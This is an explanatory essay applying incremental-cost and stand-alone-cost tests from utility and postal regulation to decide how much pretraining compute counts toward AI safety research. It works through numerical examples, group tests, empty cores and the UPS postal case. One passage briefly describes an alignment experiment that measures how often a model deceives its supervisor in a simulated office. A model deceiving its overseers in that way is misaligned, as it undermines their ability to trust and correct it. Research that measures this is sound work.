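# Incremental-Cost and Stand-Alone-Cost Bounds on the Compute Attributable to AI Safety Research

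## Shared training runs and the question of safety's share

Incremental cost and stand-alone cost are measures from regulatory economics that together bound how much of a shared cost can be attributed to one activity. Training an AI model is a large shared cost, because the developer trains it once and several groups inside the company then use it. Product teams sell access to the model, capability researchers build on it to make the next model more able, and safety researchers study it to understand it or to make it less likely to cause harm. Anyone who wants to know what part of a developer's compute (the work its chips do, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars) goes to safety research must first decide how to treat the training that all these groups depend on.

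### What a pretraining run produces

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is noise. In pretraining, engineers feed the network text from the web, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the word that comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months, over trillions of words.

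The *pretraining run* is the large first training on general data, and every later use of the model depends on its result. The run produces a file of final parameter values, which already contains the grammar, the facts and most of the problem-solving skill of the later product. Developers then use post-training, a more specialised stage, to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

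The key fact for the accounting is that the training run takes a lot of compute, while copying the resulting model takes almost none. A hundred research teams can use the same model without limiting one another's use, and the run takes the same amount of compute however many of them use it.

### What safety researchers do with the finished model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separate teams for two of the main kinds of safety research, alignment and interpretability. According to *Research*, Anthropic's overview of those teams, the alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and find ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The interpretability team studies how language models work internally.

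A typical interpretability experiment starts with a model that has already been pretrained. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. They then train a second, much smaller network to express those activations as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and check which passages activate each feature. One feature may respond to French, another to mistakes in code. To test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, they strengthen or weaken it and compare the outputs. An alignment experiment might instead place the model in a simulated office where it has an opportunity to deceive its supervisor. The researchers run the simulation several thousand times, retrain a copy of the model on different data, and measure whether the copy deceives less often.

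Only the safety programme uses the chips that record the activations or run the simulated office, and the developer could use them for other work if it closed the programme. This is *direct compute*, the compute that only one category of work uses. Capability and product work also has direct compute, such as the chips used to answer customers' questions. The pretraining run is a *shared cost*, a cost that serves two or more categories and would not fall if only one of them stopped. If the interpretability team disbanded, the run would go ahead at the same size because customers would still need a model.

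The distinction is not always clear. A safety team sometimes pretrains a small model for an experiment, and that compute is direct even though the activity is pretraining. Some safety work also goes into the product itself, such as the post-training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so the two categories overlap in a single activity.

Safety researchers might need the expensive run, or a smaller one might be enough. The research agenda of Anthropic's in-house institute restates the company's older position that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones of the day. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, holds a similar view. Its *Compute Cluster* page offers researchers outside the industry free use of 80 A100 chips, an Nvidia processor from 2020, on the grounds that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models,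 which are expensive to run.

Such a cluster supplies only direct compute. It is far too small to pretrain a frontier model, so an outsider who wants to study a large model there has to use one that somebody else has trained, usually an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the parameters. The outsider's research then depends on a pretraining run to which the outsider contributed nothing. This can be taken to mean that the run costs safety research nothing, or that somebody else is paying safety's share of the cost. The same disagreement arises inside a developer, where more money is at stake.

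### How far the percentage moves

Suppose that a developer uses 100 units of compute in a year: 60 for the pretraining run, 4 for safety experiments, and 36 for the direct compute of capability and product work. If the pretraining run is left out of safety's share, safety research accounts for 4 percent of the developer's compute. If the whole run is included, on the grounds that the safety researchers could have done nothing without the model, the same experiments bring the share to 64 percent. But capability and product work also depended on the model, so by the same reasoning their share would be 96 percent, and the two shares would add up to 160 percent of the compute used.

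These numbers are hypothetical, and they make the run larger than the published evidence suggests. The best estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They define a final training run as both the pretraining and post-training of a released model, so pretraining alone would account for somewhat less. They estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The remaining money went to uses such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

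If the shared run takes up OpenAI's proportion of research and development compute and safety experiments still take up an assumed 4 percent, counting the run toward safety raises safety's share from 4 to about 14 percent. At MiniMax's proportion, the share rises to about 27 percent. Both increases are smaller than the one to 64 percent, but the resulting shares are still between three and seven times the original.

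The final run may also understate the shared cost. Denain and Wu point out that developing a model costs much more than its last training run, because the developer must first find out which methods work. If that exploration counts as part of making the model that everybody uses, the shared cost could again exceed half of the total. It is unclear how much of the exploration should count, since some experiments serve only the next model or lead nowhere.

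The Epoch AI figures are in dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. The total in these estimates also excludes the compute used to serve customers, and including it would lower every percentage in the last two paragraphs.

### Why outsiders ask for a percentage

Pledges, disclosures and proposed legal minimums for safety research are all stated as percentages of compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic reported that safety research used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). *How to pace the US frontier*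 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) floats a compulsory minimum of, for example, 25 percent.

People outside the companies want such figures because they otherwise see little of what goes on inside. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it is publishing so that the public, third parties and governments have better visibility. Compute is also easier to check than most things a developer could report. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how their compute divides between AI research and development, safety research and outside customers, and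 independent auditors to verify the reports. Otherwise, a company that had agreed to slow down could continue the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

The percentage is an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned, as IT之家 reports, that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so a low share need not mean a small programme. But once a promise or law includes a percentage, it matters whether the shared run counts as safety compute. If a rule required the hypothetical developer to devote at least 25 percent of its compute to safety, counting the run would put it at more than twice the required share. Otherwise, its safety experiments would have to grow about sixfold, from 4 units to 25.

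Comparisons with other industries raise the same difficulty. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) arrives at 25 percent partly by analogy with nuclear plants, which ptd says often spend 20 to 30 percent of capital costs on safety. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to building a plant is probably the pretraining run. Applying the analogy therefore requires an estimate of how much of that run to attribute to safety, which the comparison alone does not provide.

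### A floor and a ceiling

Existing schemes for sorting compute tend to put each piece of work in a single category. Gan's economic model divides a developer's compute into shares for capability research, safety research and customers. The shares add up to one, so every unit has exactly one use, and training stronger models counts as capability research. This division suits Gan's question of whether extra safety compute should come at the expense of customers or of capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and classify it as capabilities or non-capabilities, with anything that advances both safety and capabilities counted as capabilities. This strict rule clearly serves their aim of making it hard for a company to disguise capability research as something else. Neither scheme allows for a cost shared by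 several users.

Regulators of utilities, railways and postal services have long dealt with shared costs, and the two tests come from their work. Consider a railway line that carries both passengers and freight. Both use the same track bed, bridges and signals, and passengers may complain that their fares are paying for the freight. A regulator can first calculate how much the railway would save if it stopped carrying freight and changed nothing else. Freight customers should pay at least this amount, which includes the wagons, the crews and the extra wear on the rails, because the railway bears those costs only to serve them. The regulator can then calculate what a line for freight alone would cost. Freight customers should pay no more than that, because otherwise they would do better to leave and build their own line. The range between the two amounts is often wide, and within it neither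 group can show that it is subsidising the other.

The *incremental cost* of safety research, which sets the floor, is a developer's total compute with the safety programme minus its total compute without it. For a team that only studies finished models, this is close to the team's direct compute, or 4 units in the example. The *stand-alone cost*, which sets the ceiling, is the least compute needed to do the same safety research if no capability or product work existed. The ceiling is much harder to estimate because it depends on which model the research requires. Researchers who need a frontier model that nobody else would train for them would have to do the entire run themselves, which puts the ceiling at 64 units. If an open-weight model would serve them equally well, the ceiling drops to little more than the 4 units they already use.

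No published work appears to have applied these tests to the compute of AI safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), one of the closer attempts at accounting rules, proposes seven principles for measuring development cost and compute. It addresses laws that take effect once a model or developer passes a threshold, and it seeks standards that companies cannot easily game and that do not discourage responsible risk mitigation. Such a threshold requires a reliable total, and dividing that total among the activities that share it is a further problem.

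The accounts could attribute none, all, or part of a shared pretraining run to safety research. The case for none is that the developer would have trained the model anyway, which puts the compute attributed to safety at its lower bound. The case for all is that without the model there would be nothing to study. The case for part is that safety research is one of several users of something they all need. Somebody then has to choose a rule for setting safety's part, and different rules can give very different figures.

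## How incremental cost and stand-alone cost bound a share

The two tests exclude some of those figures before anyone chooses a rule. The economist Gerald Faulhaber set them out in *Cross-Subsidization* (1975), an article on pricing in public enterprises. *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products* (Sidak, 2015) calls Faulhaber's article a standard reference for scholars and regulators. Faulhaber wanted to detect cross-subsidy, which occurs when a firm covers its losses on one service with extra revenue from another. For example, a post office might raise the price of letters, where it has a monopoly, and sell parcel delivery below cost to drive out competitors.

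Similar limits had come up decades earlier in the planning of public dams. The 1933 law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency, required it to divide the costs of its projects among their purposes, mainly navigation, flood control and electric power. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, quotes criteria that Ransmeier suggested for this in 1942. No purpose should be charged more than it would cost to achieve at a separate site, and no two purposes should together be charged more than a project for just those two would cost. Both are stand-alone limits. According to Sidak, Faulhaber's central contribution was to prove that such limits are equivalent to limits based on incremental cost if the firm breaks even.

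### Floors and ceilings for single categories

Both tests start from hypothetical costs. Let N be the set of all categories and S any non-empty subset of N. C(S) is the least it would cost to do the work of the categories in S if no other category existed. The amount of work stays fixed, so for safety research C(S) is the cost of the same experiments, not of a smaller programme.

For a single category i, the limits are:

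- Floor (incremental cost): C(N) − C(N without i)
- Ceiling (stand-alone cost): C(i alone)

According to Sidak, the floor is a category's cost if the firm adds it last, when the other categories already cover all shared needs. The ceiling is its cost if the firm adds it first, when it has to cover all of its needs itself.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on a pretraining run, another 60 directly on capability and product work, and 5 directly on safety research, for a total of 165. Suppose also that either kind of work would need the same run if it were done alone. Without safety research, the developer would use 160 units, so safety's floor is 5 units, or 3.0 percent of the total. Safety research alone would need the run and its own 5 units, so its ceiling is 105 units, or 63.6 percent. The same calculation gives capability and product work a floor of 60 units (36.4 percent)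 and a ceiling of 160 (97.0 percent).

The two floors add up to 65, which leaves 100 units that neither category causes by itself. NERA, an economics consultancy, explained in a 2001 report for Britain's rail regulator that a gap like this appears whenever two things cost less to produce together than separately, and that the gap is their joint or common cost. The two ceilings add up to 265 because both include the run.

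The definition of C(S) uses least cost because a firm's actual spending can hide a subsidy. *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets* (Baseman, 1981) gives an example of two services that separate firms could supply for 40 each. A single company supplies both, spending 50 on shared inputs and 20 on each service. Its total of 90 is 10 more than the separate firms would spend, but by its own books the first service adds only 20. The company can therefore sell that service for slightly less than 40, undercut any competitor and still pass the incremental-cost test. Customers of the second service, where the company has a monopoly, then pay more than 50 for a service that a separate firm could supply for 40.

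Supplying both services costs least, 80 in total, when separate firms provide them. The correct floor for the first service is therefore 80 − 40 = 40, and a price below 40 fails the test.

Baseman also shows that a company can lower its measured incremental cost by substituting shared inputs for inputs that serve only one market, even when this raises its total cost. A developer required to meet a minimum safety share would have the opposite incentive. It could record some shared compute as its safety teams' direct compute, which would raise safety's apparent floor without adding any research.

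The cheapest alternative can also come from outside the firm. *Subsidy-Free Pricing*, a Regulation Body of Knowledge reference entry for utility regulators, calls prices subsidy-free if no customer or group of customers could get the service more cheaply from another supplier or technology. The ceiling of 105 therefore assumes that no open-weight model would be an adequate substitute.

### Why the two tests agree

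Once the charges cover total cost exactly, a category passes the floor test if and only if the rest of the categories, taken together, pass the ceiling test. To see why, let x be the charge to category i. The category passes the floor test if

x ≥ C(N) − C(N without i).

Moving x to the right-hand side and C(N without i) to the left gives

C(N without i) ≥ C(N) − x.

Because the charges add up to C(N), the right-hand side is the total charge to the other categories. The left-hand side is the least it would cost to do those categories' work without i, which is their ceiling as a group. The second inequality is therefore the ceiling test for the other categories as a group. Each step also works in reverse, and the same proof holds if i is a group of categories.

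In the example, if the accounts attribute only 3 units to safety research, 2 below its floor, capability and product work gets 162, which is 2 above its ceiling. If they instead attribute 110 units to safety research, 5 above its ceiling, capability and product work gets 55, which is 5 below its floor. With only two categories, checking safety research against its floor and ceiling therefore also checks the other category against its own.

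### Firms that do not break even

The proof requires revenue to equal total cost, but many regulated firms make a profit or a loss. The US Postal Service, for example, reported a loss every year from 2010 to 2014, including $15.7 billion in 2012.

Suppose a firm sells both services and has the same costs as the developer in the example: 100 shared, 60 for the main service and 5 for the small one. The main service earns 150 and the small one earns 3, so the firm loses 12. The small service earns less than its floor of 5. But customers of the main service pay 150 for a service that would cost 160 to provide alone, so they are not funding the small service's losses. The firm's owners or lenders cover the shortfall.

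Sidak concludes that the incremental-cost test can wrongly indicate a cross-subsidy in a loss-making firm, and that only the stand-alone test is appropriate there. But passing the stand-alone test does not guarantee that each service covers its own incremental cost, as the small service's shortfall shows.

Conversely, a profitable firm's customers can pay more than the stand-alone cost of one service without subsidizing another. If the main service earned 170 and the small one 8, the firm would make a profit of 13. The main service would earn more than its stand-alone cost, but the small service would cover its incremental cost, so the excess would go to the owners.

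If revenue exceeds total cost by a profit P, the floor test for category i allows the other categories to pay up to C(N without i) + P, which is P above their ceiling. If there is a loss, P is negative and the limit is below their ceiling.

Borrmann and Zauner (2004), in *Cross-subsidization when Firms Are Allowed to make Non-zero Profits*, address this difficulty by generalising both tests to firms that earn positive profits, and prove an equivalence result for the new versions. The European Commission took a simpler approach in its 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, the German postal company. According to the consultancy Swiss Economics, the Commission looked for both a service that earned less than its incremental cost and another service or bundle that earned more than its stand-alone cost. Neither the loss-making firm nor the profitable one above meets both conditions.

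Whether a firm breaks even can depend on an accounting choice. The Postal Service reported a loss of $5.3 billion for 2014, after expenses that included $8.7 billion for retirees' health benefits. Sidak argues that the true cost of those benefits for the year was $3.2 billion, which would turn the loss into a small profit.

Compute shares avoid the problem because they have no equivalent of profit or loss. They add up to 100 percent as long as the developer assigns all of its compute, including abandoned training runs and chips that sit idle between experiments. If a developer reports 20 percent of its compute as "unallocated", the other categories add up to only 80 percent, and the equivalence fails as it does for a loss-making firm. The developer can restore the equivalence by assigning the unallocated compute or removing it from the total.

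### Why groups need their own tests

A firm with more than two services can pass the cross-subsidy test for each service separately and still have a cross-subsidy. Suppose the 5 units of safety compute consist of 2 for interpretability, 1 for auditing (testing finished models for hidden or dangerous behaviour) and 2 for a shared toolkit. The toolkit might record and store a model's activations for both teams, and either team would need all of it even if the other did not exist.

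If the interpretability team closed, the developer would save 2 units and would still run the toolkit for the auditors. If the auditing team closed, the developer would save 1 unit. The two teams' separate floors therefore sum to 3. If both teams closed, the developer would also shut down the toolkit and would save 5 units. Capability and product work doesn't use the toolkit, so the limits for every group smaller than the whole are as follows.

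| Group | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 2 | 104 |
| Auditing | 1 | 103 |
| Interpretability and auditing | 5 | 105 |
| Capability and product work | 60 | 160 |
| Interpretability with capability and product work | 62 | 164 |
| Auditing with capability and product work | 61 | 163 |

Suppose the accounts assign 2 units to interpretability and 1 to auditing. Each team's share meets its own floor, but the other 162 units are assigned to capability and product work, including 2 for a toolkit that it never uses. This allocation fails the test on the pair, because the two teams' combined share is 3 units and their joint floor is 5.

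Testing only the ceiling for each activity can also miss a bad allocation. If interpretability and auditing carry 60 units each and capability and product work carries 45, all three are far below their ceilings. But the two safety teams carry 120 units between them, although they could do their work together on their own with 105. Capability and product work carries less than the 60 units of direct compute it uses.

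The difference can be large in practice. Young's figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority imply incremental costs of about $45 million for navigation and $34 million for flood control, or $79 million in all, but about $162 million for the two together. Removing just one purpose would have saved comparatively little, because the other would still have required much of the same construction.

A developer should calculate safety's floor for the programme as a whole. Adding up only the compute that each team uses exclusively would miss the shared toolkit, which makes up 40 percent of the safety programme's direct compute in the example. The more infrastructure the safety teams share, the more the sum leaves out.

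Testing every group soon becomes impractical, since n categories form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Young describes a plan for 18 municipalities in southern Sweden to share a water supply, where a complete test would have required cost estimates for 262,143 groups. The analysts combined the municipalities into six units according to geography and existing pipes, leaving 63 groups. A developer could similarly merge teams that share most of their tools, but could not use the merged figures to divide costs between those teams.

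### Common errors in applying the tests

Faulhaber returned to the subject after thirty years because people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests. The title of his new article, *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (Faulhaber 2005), refers to the case where testing services one at a time fails. Sidak cites the article for the rule that every combination of services must cover its incremental cost.

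FTI Consulting's *Testing for Cross-Subsidisation* (2016) reports Faulhaber's observation that the stand-alone test must also cover every service and every possible group of services, and that people often miss this "key insight". FTI Consulting wrote for Royal Mail, which had an interest in how the British regulator tested for cross-subsidies, but the requirement follows from the mathematics. It is easy to miss because textbook examples usually have two services, and testing each service separately is enough when a two-service firm breaks even.

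Sidak warns of two other confusions. The first is between incremental and marginal cost. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as a parcel or an experiment. Incremental cost covers the whole service, including fixed costs the firm incurs only for it. For the safety programme, the marginal cost of an experiment might be a few chip-hours, while the incremental cost also includes building the toolkit.

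Adding a service can cost more than dropping it saves, because a firm cannot recover everything it has already spent on the service, such as the advertising for its launch. Sidak criticises a 2014 paper by John Panzar for the US postal regulator on this point. A developer that closed its safety programme in December would likewise not recover the compute the programme had used since January. The floor for the year should still include that compute, since the developer would not have used it without the programme.

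Incremental cost also depends on the period considered, particularly when it is measured in dollars. FTI Consulting distinguishes short-run incremental cost, which takes a firm's capacity as fixed, from long-run incremental cost, which allows capacity to change. A developer that has already bought its chips would save little more than the cost of electricity if it stopped safety experiments for a month, but over several years it could buy fewer chips. Cross-subsidy cases more often use the long-run measure. A floor in chip-hours depends less on the period, because it counts chip use whether or not the developer could have avoided buying the chips.

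It is also a mistake to treat a service as subsidised because it earns less than its share under some formula for dividing the shared cost. FTI Consulting cites economists who reject this test because different formulas are partly arbitrary and can give widely different results. In the example, a formula that assigned half of the run to safety research would give it a charge of 55. A charge of 20 would be well below that but still subsidy-free.

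### When no subsidy-free charges exist

Sometimes there is also no set of charges that satisfies all the floors and ceilings. Suppose three categories cost 100 each alone, 120 for any pair and 200 for all three. Sharing is worthwhile because the cheapest alternative, serving two categories together and the third separately, costs 220, but no division of the 200 is subsidy-free.

The ceiling for each pair of categories is 120, so the charges to the three pairs can add up to at most 360. This sum counts each charge twice because every category belongs to two pairs. The three charges can therefore total at most 180, leaving 20 of the 200 units that can't be charged to any category without exceeding a ceiling. The floors can't all be met either, because each category adds 200 − 120 = 80 to the cost of the other two, and three floors of 80 add up to 240, or 120 percent of the total.

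An equal division assigns each category about 67, well below its stand-alone cost of 100. But it assigns any two categories a combined total of about 133, more than the 120 that the pair would cost on its own.

Game theorists study such problems as cooperative games, in which any group of players can leave and make its own arrangements. In Faulhaber's version, as Baseman explains, the players are the customers in each market. The *core* of a cost game is the set of charges that cover the total cost and give no group a reason to leave. The core is therefore the set of subsidy-free charges, and here it is empty.

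One option is to drop the requirement that the charges cover the full cost. *Algorithmic Solutions* (2023) calls the set of charges that are then possible the "almost core" and studies how to find the largest total among them. In the example, the largest total is 180, with a charge of 60 to each category. Regulators could cover the other 20 with an outside subsidy, but compute shares have no outside source, so the missing 10 percent would have to appear as unallocated.

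The core is empty here because the saving from sharing shrinks too quickly. Adding a second category to the first costs 20, but adding the third costs 80. Young cites a 1971 theorem by Lloyd Shapley that guarantees a nonempty core if the cost of adding a category never rises as the group it joins grows. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Young calls it quite strong.

Ordinary economies of scale do not guarantee that costs can be divided so that no group would do better on its own. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, describe seven water users who can save 63 by cooperating, while any five of them can save 48. However the seven divide the 63, the five who receive the least get at most 45 in total and would do better by themselves. Larger groups always save more in this example, but each additional user eventually adds less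 to the saving than the one before.

A shared pretraining run does not cause this problem if its cost is the same whoever uses it. Charges are subsidy-free when each cost is divided only among the categories that need it. Safety research and product work can split the run in any proportion, interpretability and auditing can split the toolkit, and each category carries its own direct compute. No group then carries more than the full cost of the things it uses, which is its stand-alone cost. Every ceiling therefore holds, and by the equivalence every floor does too. Any division of the 100-unit run in the running example is subsidy-free for this reason.

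The core also stays non-empty when categories need runs of different sizes, as long as the largest run serves them all. Airports have costs of this kind, because a runway long enough for the biggest aircraft also serves the smaller ones. In the data Young gives for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, the annual capital cost of a runway was 65,899 for the smallest type of aircraft and 117,676 for a Boeing 707. All aircraft can share the cost of the first stretch, and only the larger ones need to pay for the extra length. If safety researchers could do their work with a smaller model, their ceiling would fall, but subsidy-free charges would still exist.

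The core could be empty if a single run could not serve everyone well. One group might need a model that has never seen certain dangerous material, another a model trained at length on computer code, and a third a model small enough to study in detail. Any two groups might be able to share a compromise that takes little more compute than one run, while all three together need almost two full runs. The costs for one, two and three groups might then be 100, 120 and 200. Developers seem to base many uses on one pretrained model, which suggests that their costs are usually closer to those of the runway. When their costs do not follow that pattern, floors that add up to more than 100 percent are a clear sign that no subsidy-free division exists.

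### Bounding a charge when there is no revenue

Applying the tests to safety research changes what they measure. In their original use, they compare revenue with cost. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, describes the stand-alone test as a way to find out whether a service is the source of a cross-subsidy, and the incremental test as a way to find out whether it is the recipient. A safety research team earns no revenue. Under a literal incremental test, its revenue of zero would fall below the floor of 5 units, so safety research would count as subsidised. The same would be true of a programme of any size and of most other research inside a company, so the result would show only that the developer pays for its own research.

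For compute shares, a charge has to replace revenue. The charge is the amount of compute that the accounts assign to safety research, and the tests limit how low or high it can be. A charge below 5 units would assign to others some of the compute that only safety teams used. A charge above 105 units would assign safety research more compute than it would need if the rest of the company did not exist. A charge of 40 units is within the bounds, but it describes how the developer used its compute and is not a payment anyone has made. It is therefore no evidence that the safety programme covers its costs or that customers do not fund it.

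The Tennessee Valley Authority is a closer precedent than the post office, because Ransmeier's limits applied to charges that the accounts assigned to purposes. Flood control, for instance, has no customers who pay for it by the unit. In Young's figures, navigation's own limits mean that its share could be between 11 and 40 percent of the joint cost of about $413 million. The group tests further narrow the choice of allocation, since the other two purposes also have limits, singly and in pairs.

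Without revenue, the reasons for the two limits also change. Young and colleagues justify the ceiling mainly as an incentive to cooperate. In their example, three towns could build a joint waterworks for $10.6 million. Dividing that cost by population would charge the largest town $7.07 million, but it could supply itself for $6.5 million, so it would have good reason to refuse. They justify the floor as a matter of fairness that applies even if cooperation is compulsory, because a group that pays less than the cost it adds leaves others to pay the difference.

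The argument from incentives carries little weight inside a company, because a safety team cannot take its share of the compute and train a frontier model elsewhere. However, because the tests are equivalent, the fairness argument for floors also supports safety's ceiling. If safety research is assigned more than 105 units, capability and product work must be assigned less than its incremental cost of 60, and the accounts then count chips used to answer customers' questions as safety compute.

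Demand also complicates compute shares less than it complicates prices. *Suggestions for a Game-Theoretic Approach to Public Utility Pricing and Cost Allocation* argues that an analysis of cross-subsidy must include demand as well as cost. Customers buy less when a price rises, which changes how much the firm produces and its costs. Nobody pays a percentage in a published report, and the experiments it describes have already taken place, so the analysis can treat the quantities as fixed.

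This would change if a developer deducted part of the pretraining run from its safety team's compute budget. If the team had a budget of 25 units and the developer deducted 20, the team could still run its 5 units of experiments. If the developer deducted 23, the team could run only 2 units of experiments, which would lower the floor.

Holding the research programme fixed makes the ceiling somewhat artificial. A developer with no products might never spend 100 units on a training run to do 5 units of experiments, and might choose research that needs less compute. The stand-alone cost of the existing programme would still be 105, because it measures the compute needed for the same work, whether or not anyone would choose to do it. A high ceiling may therefore reflect research that happens only because the model already exists.

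## The view that safety work should carry none of the run

Much safety research is possible only because a developer has already trained a model for other reasons. The case for attributing none of the pretraining run to safety research starts from the fact that the run would take the same 100 units of compute if the safety teams closed. On this view, safety research in the running example would account for only its floor of 5 units, or 3.0 percent of the total.

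### The argument from causation

This view rests on the principle that a cost belongs to the activity that causes it. An activity causes a cost if stopping the activity, with everything else unchanged, would eliminate the cost. An interpretability team therefore causes the chip-hours it uses to record activations, but not the run that produced the model, just as a historian who reads in a public library does not cause the city to build it.

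Efficiency is another argument for this view. Jamison, of the Public Utility Research Center in Florida, explains that efficiency generally requires prices to reflect marginal cost. The marginal cost of access to an existing model is close to zero, so a developer that charged its researchers much more would discourage them from using it. Jamison adds that people sometimes judge fairness by how evenly a firm divides its past costs, so an efficient price can still look unfair.

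Leaving out the run also makes a percentage harder to inflate. Suppose the accounts assign half of the run to safety research, which gives it 55 of the 165 units, or 33.3 percent. If the developer then doubles the size of its run and changes nothing else, safety research's share rises to 105 of 265 units, or 39.6 percent. The developer could therefore pass a legal minimum of 35 percent without any extra experiments. If the accounts assign none of the run to safety research, its share falls from 3.0 to 1.9 percent. This describes the change better, since the experiments stayed the same while the developer's total compute grew.

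### Why economists turned against full allocation

The alternative to charging only incremental cost is full allocation, also called fully distributed cost, in which an accountant uses a formula to divide all of the shared cost among the services. Gabel (1996) recounts that parties in telephone rate cases after the Second World War argued over whether to base rates on incremental costs or on fully distributed historical costs. The debate waned in the 1980s.

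Near the end of that debate, Baumol, Koehn and Willig (1987) attacked full allocation in *How Arbitrary Is 'Arbitrary'?*, published in the trade journal *Public Utilities Fortnightly*. In the subtitle, they looked forward to its "deserved demise". They objected that no fact about the firm's costs shows which of several reasonable formulas is right.

In the running example, an accountant could divide the run in proportion to direct compute. Safety research has 5 of the 65 direct units, so it would carry 7.7 units of the run and 12.7 units in all. A second accountant could divide the run equally, which would give safety research a total of 55 units. A third could divide it in proportion to the staff who use the model, which would give a total of 25 if a fifth of them work on safety. All three are describing the same chips doing the same work. If two accountants disagree about incremental cost,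 by contrast, they disagree about how much compute the developer would have used without its safety programme, a hypothetical question that evidence can help answer.

A formula can also change a charge when the underlying cost has not changed. If the direct compute of capability and product work rose from 60 to 95 units while the run and the safety experiments stayed the same, the first accountant would cut safety's part of the run from 7.7 units to 5.

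This argument is stronger against full allocation than for charging safety research nothing for the run. It shows that no allocation formula measures a cost that safety research causes, so a developer that wants to know what it would save by closing the programme should ignore all such formulas. But anyone who needs the charges to add up to the developer's total has to assign the run's cost to some activity. Assigning all of it to capability and product work is also an allocation, and it needs its own justification.

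Firms that benefited from low price floors also had an interest in the debate. Noll and Rivlin disputed an earlier defence of incremental cost by Baumol and Walton. Both critics had worked for MCI, which was challenging how AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, priced its competitive services. They warned that when a monopolist keeps competitors out, customers pay more for both its monopoly service and the contested one. The same worry also motivated a long dispute over American parcel prices.

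### The postal rule and the UPS case

The US Postal Service has a monopoly on ordinary letters but competes with private companies for parcels. A 2006 law bars it from subsidising competitive products with revenue from products whose markets it dominates. Each competitive product must also cover the costs that the Postal Regulatory Commission can attribute to it through "reliably identified causal relationships". Competitive products must also cover an "appropriate share" of institutional costs, which are those the Commission cannot attribute to any product.

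United Parcel Service (UPS) argued that the Commission attributed too little cost to parcels. Judge Tatel (2018), in *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. Postal Regulatory Commission*, illustrated the dispute with a truck that carries two cubic feet each of letters, postcards and parcels for one mile. The first cubic foot costs $60, because the Postal Service has to provide a truck and a driver. The second costs $50, the third $40, and so on down to $10 for the sixth. The total is $210.

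The table compares three ways of attributing this cost. The last column assumes that the regulator treats letters and postcards the same way as parcels.

| Method | Charge to parcels | Left unattributed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Commission's method before 2016 | $20 | $150 |
| UPS's proposal | $70 | $0 |
| Incremental cost, adopted in 2016 | $30 | $120 |

Under the old method, the Commission priced every cubic foot at the $10 cost of the last one. UPS wanted to divide the whole $210 in proportion to volume, which would give each product a third. The Commission instead asked what the trip would cost without parcels. Carrying only the four cubic feet of mail would cost $180, so parcels add $30.

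UPS complained that the Postal Service was giving its competitive products nearly all the savings from its large scale. A private company has no monopoly product to cover the high cost of the first units, so it could not match the resulting prices. UPS also argued from the wording of the law. It read "institutional costs" as overhead unrelated to production, which would exclude the cost of trucks and drivers. Under the law, "direct and indirect" costs are attributable, and UPS took these to include costs that several products cause jointly.

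The Commission replied that UPS's method depended on unverifiable assumptions. To work out the cost of the first units, the Postal Service would need to know what its operations would cost with almost no mail, and it has never operated that way. UPS proposed extrapolating from costs at current volumes, but the Commission accepted extrapolation only over the small range of volumes where it had evidence. The Commission also saw no evidence that a product's share of the expensive early units equals its share of the volume.

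UPS then accused the Commission of relying on an even less verifiable assumption, that every product is the last one onto the truck. The court rejected this in May 2018. Tatel wrote that the Commission had simply declined to assume that a product cost more than the minimum it could reliably assign, because going further "necessitates guesswork". The court also accepted the Commission's reading of the law, under which institutional costs are whatever remains after attribution. The Supreme Court turned down UPS's appeal without comment, according to FreightWaves' *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal challenging USPS parcel cost structure*. In a later case, *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. PRC*, the D.C. Circuit said it had "broadly sanctioned" the incremental-cost approach.

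The reasoning also applies well to safety research. An auditor can establish that safety teams used 5 units of compute. Any larger figure requires an assumption about how much of the run was "for" safety, and there may be no evidence to confirm that assumption.

The type of cost in dispute strengthens the comparison. UPS wanted the Commission to attribute more of the costs that vary with mail volume. It did not ask the Commission to attribute fixed costs such as executive salaries, which its own lawyers described as institutional. A pretraining run is closer to a fixed cost because it takes the same compute however many teams use the model, so even UPS's method would probably have left it unattributed.

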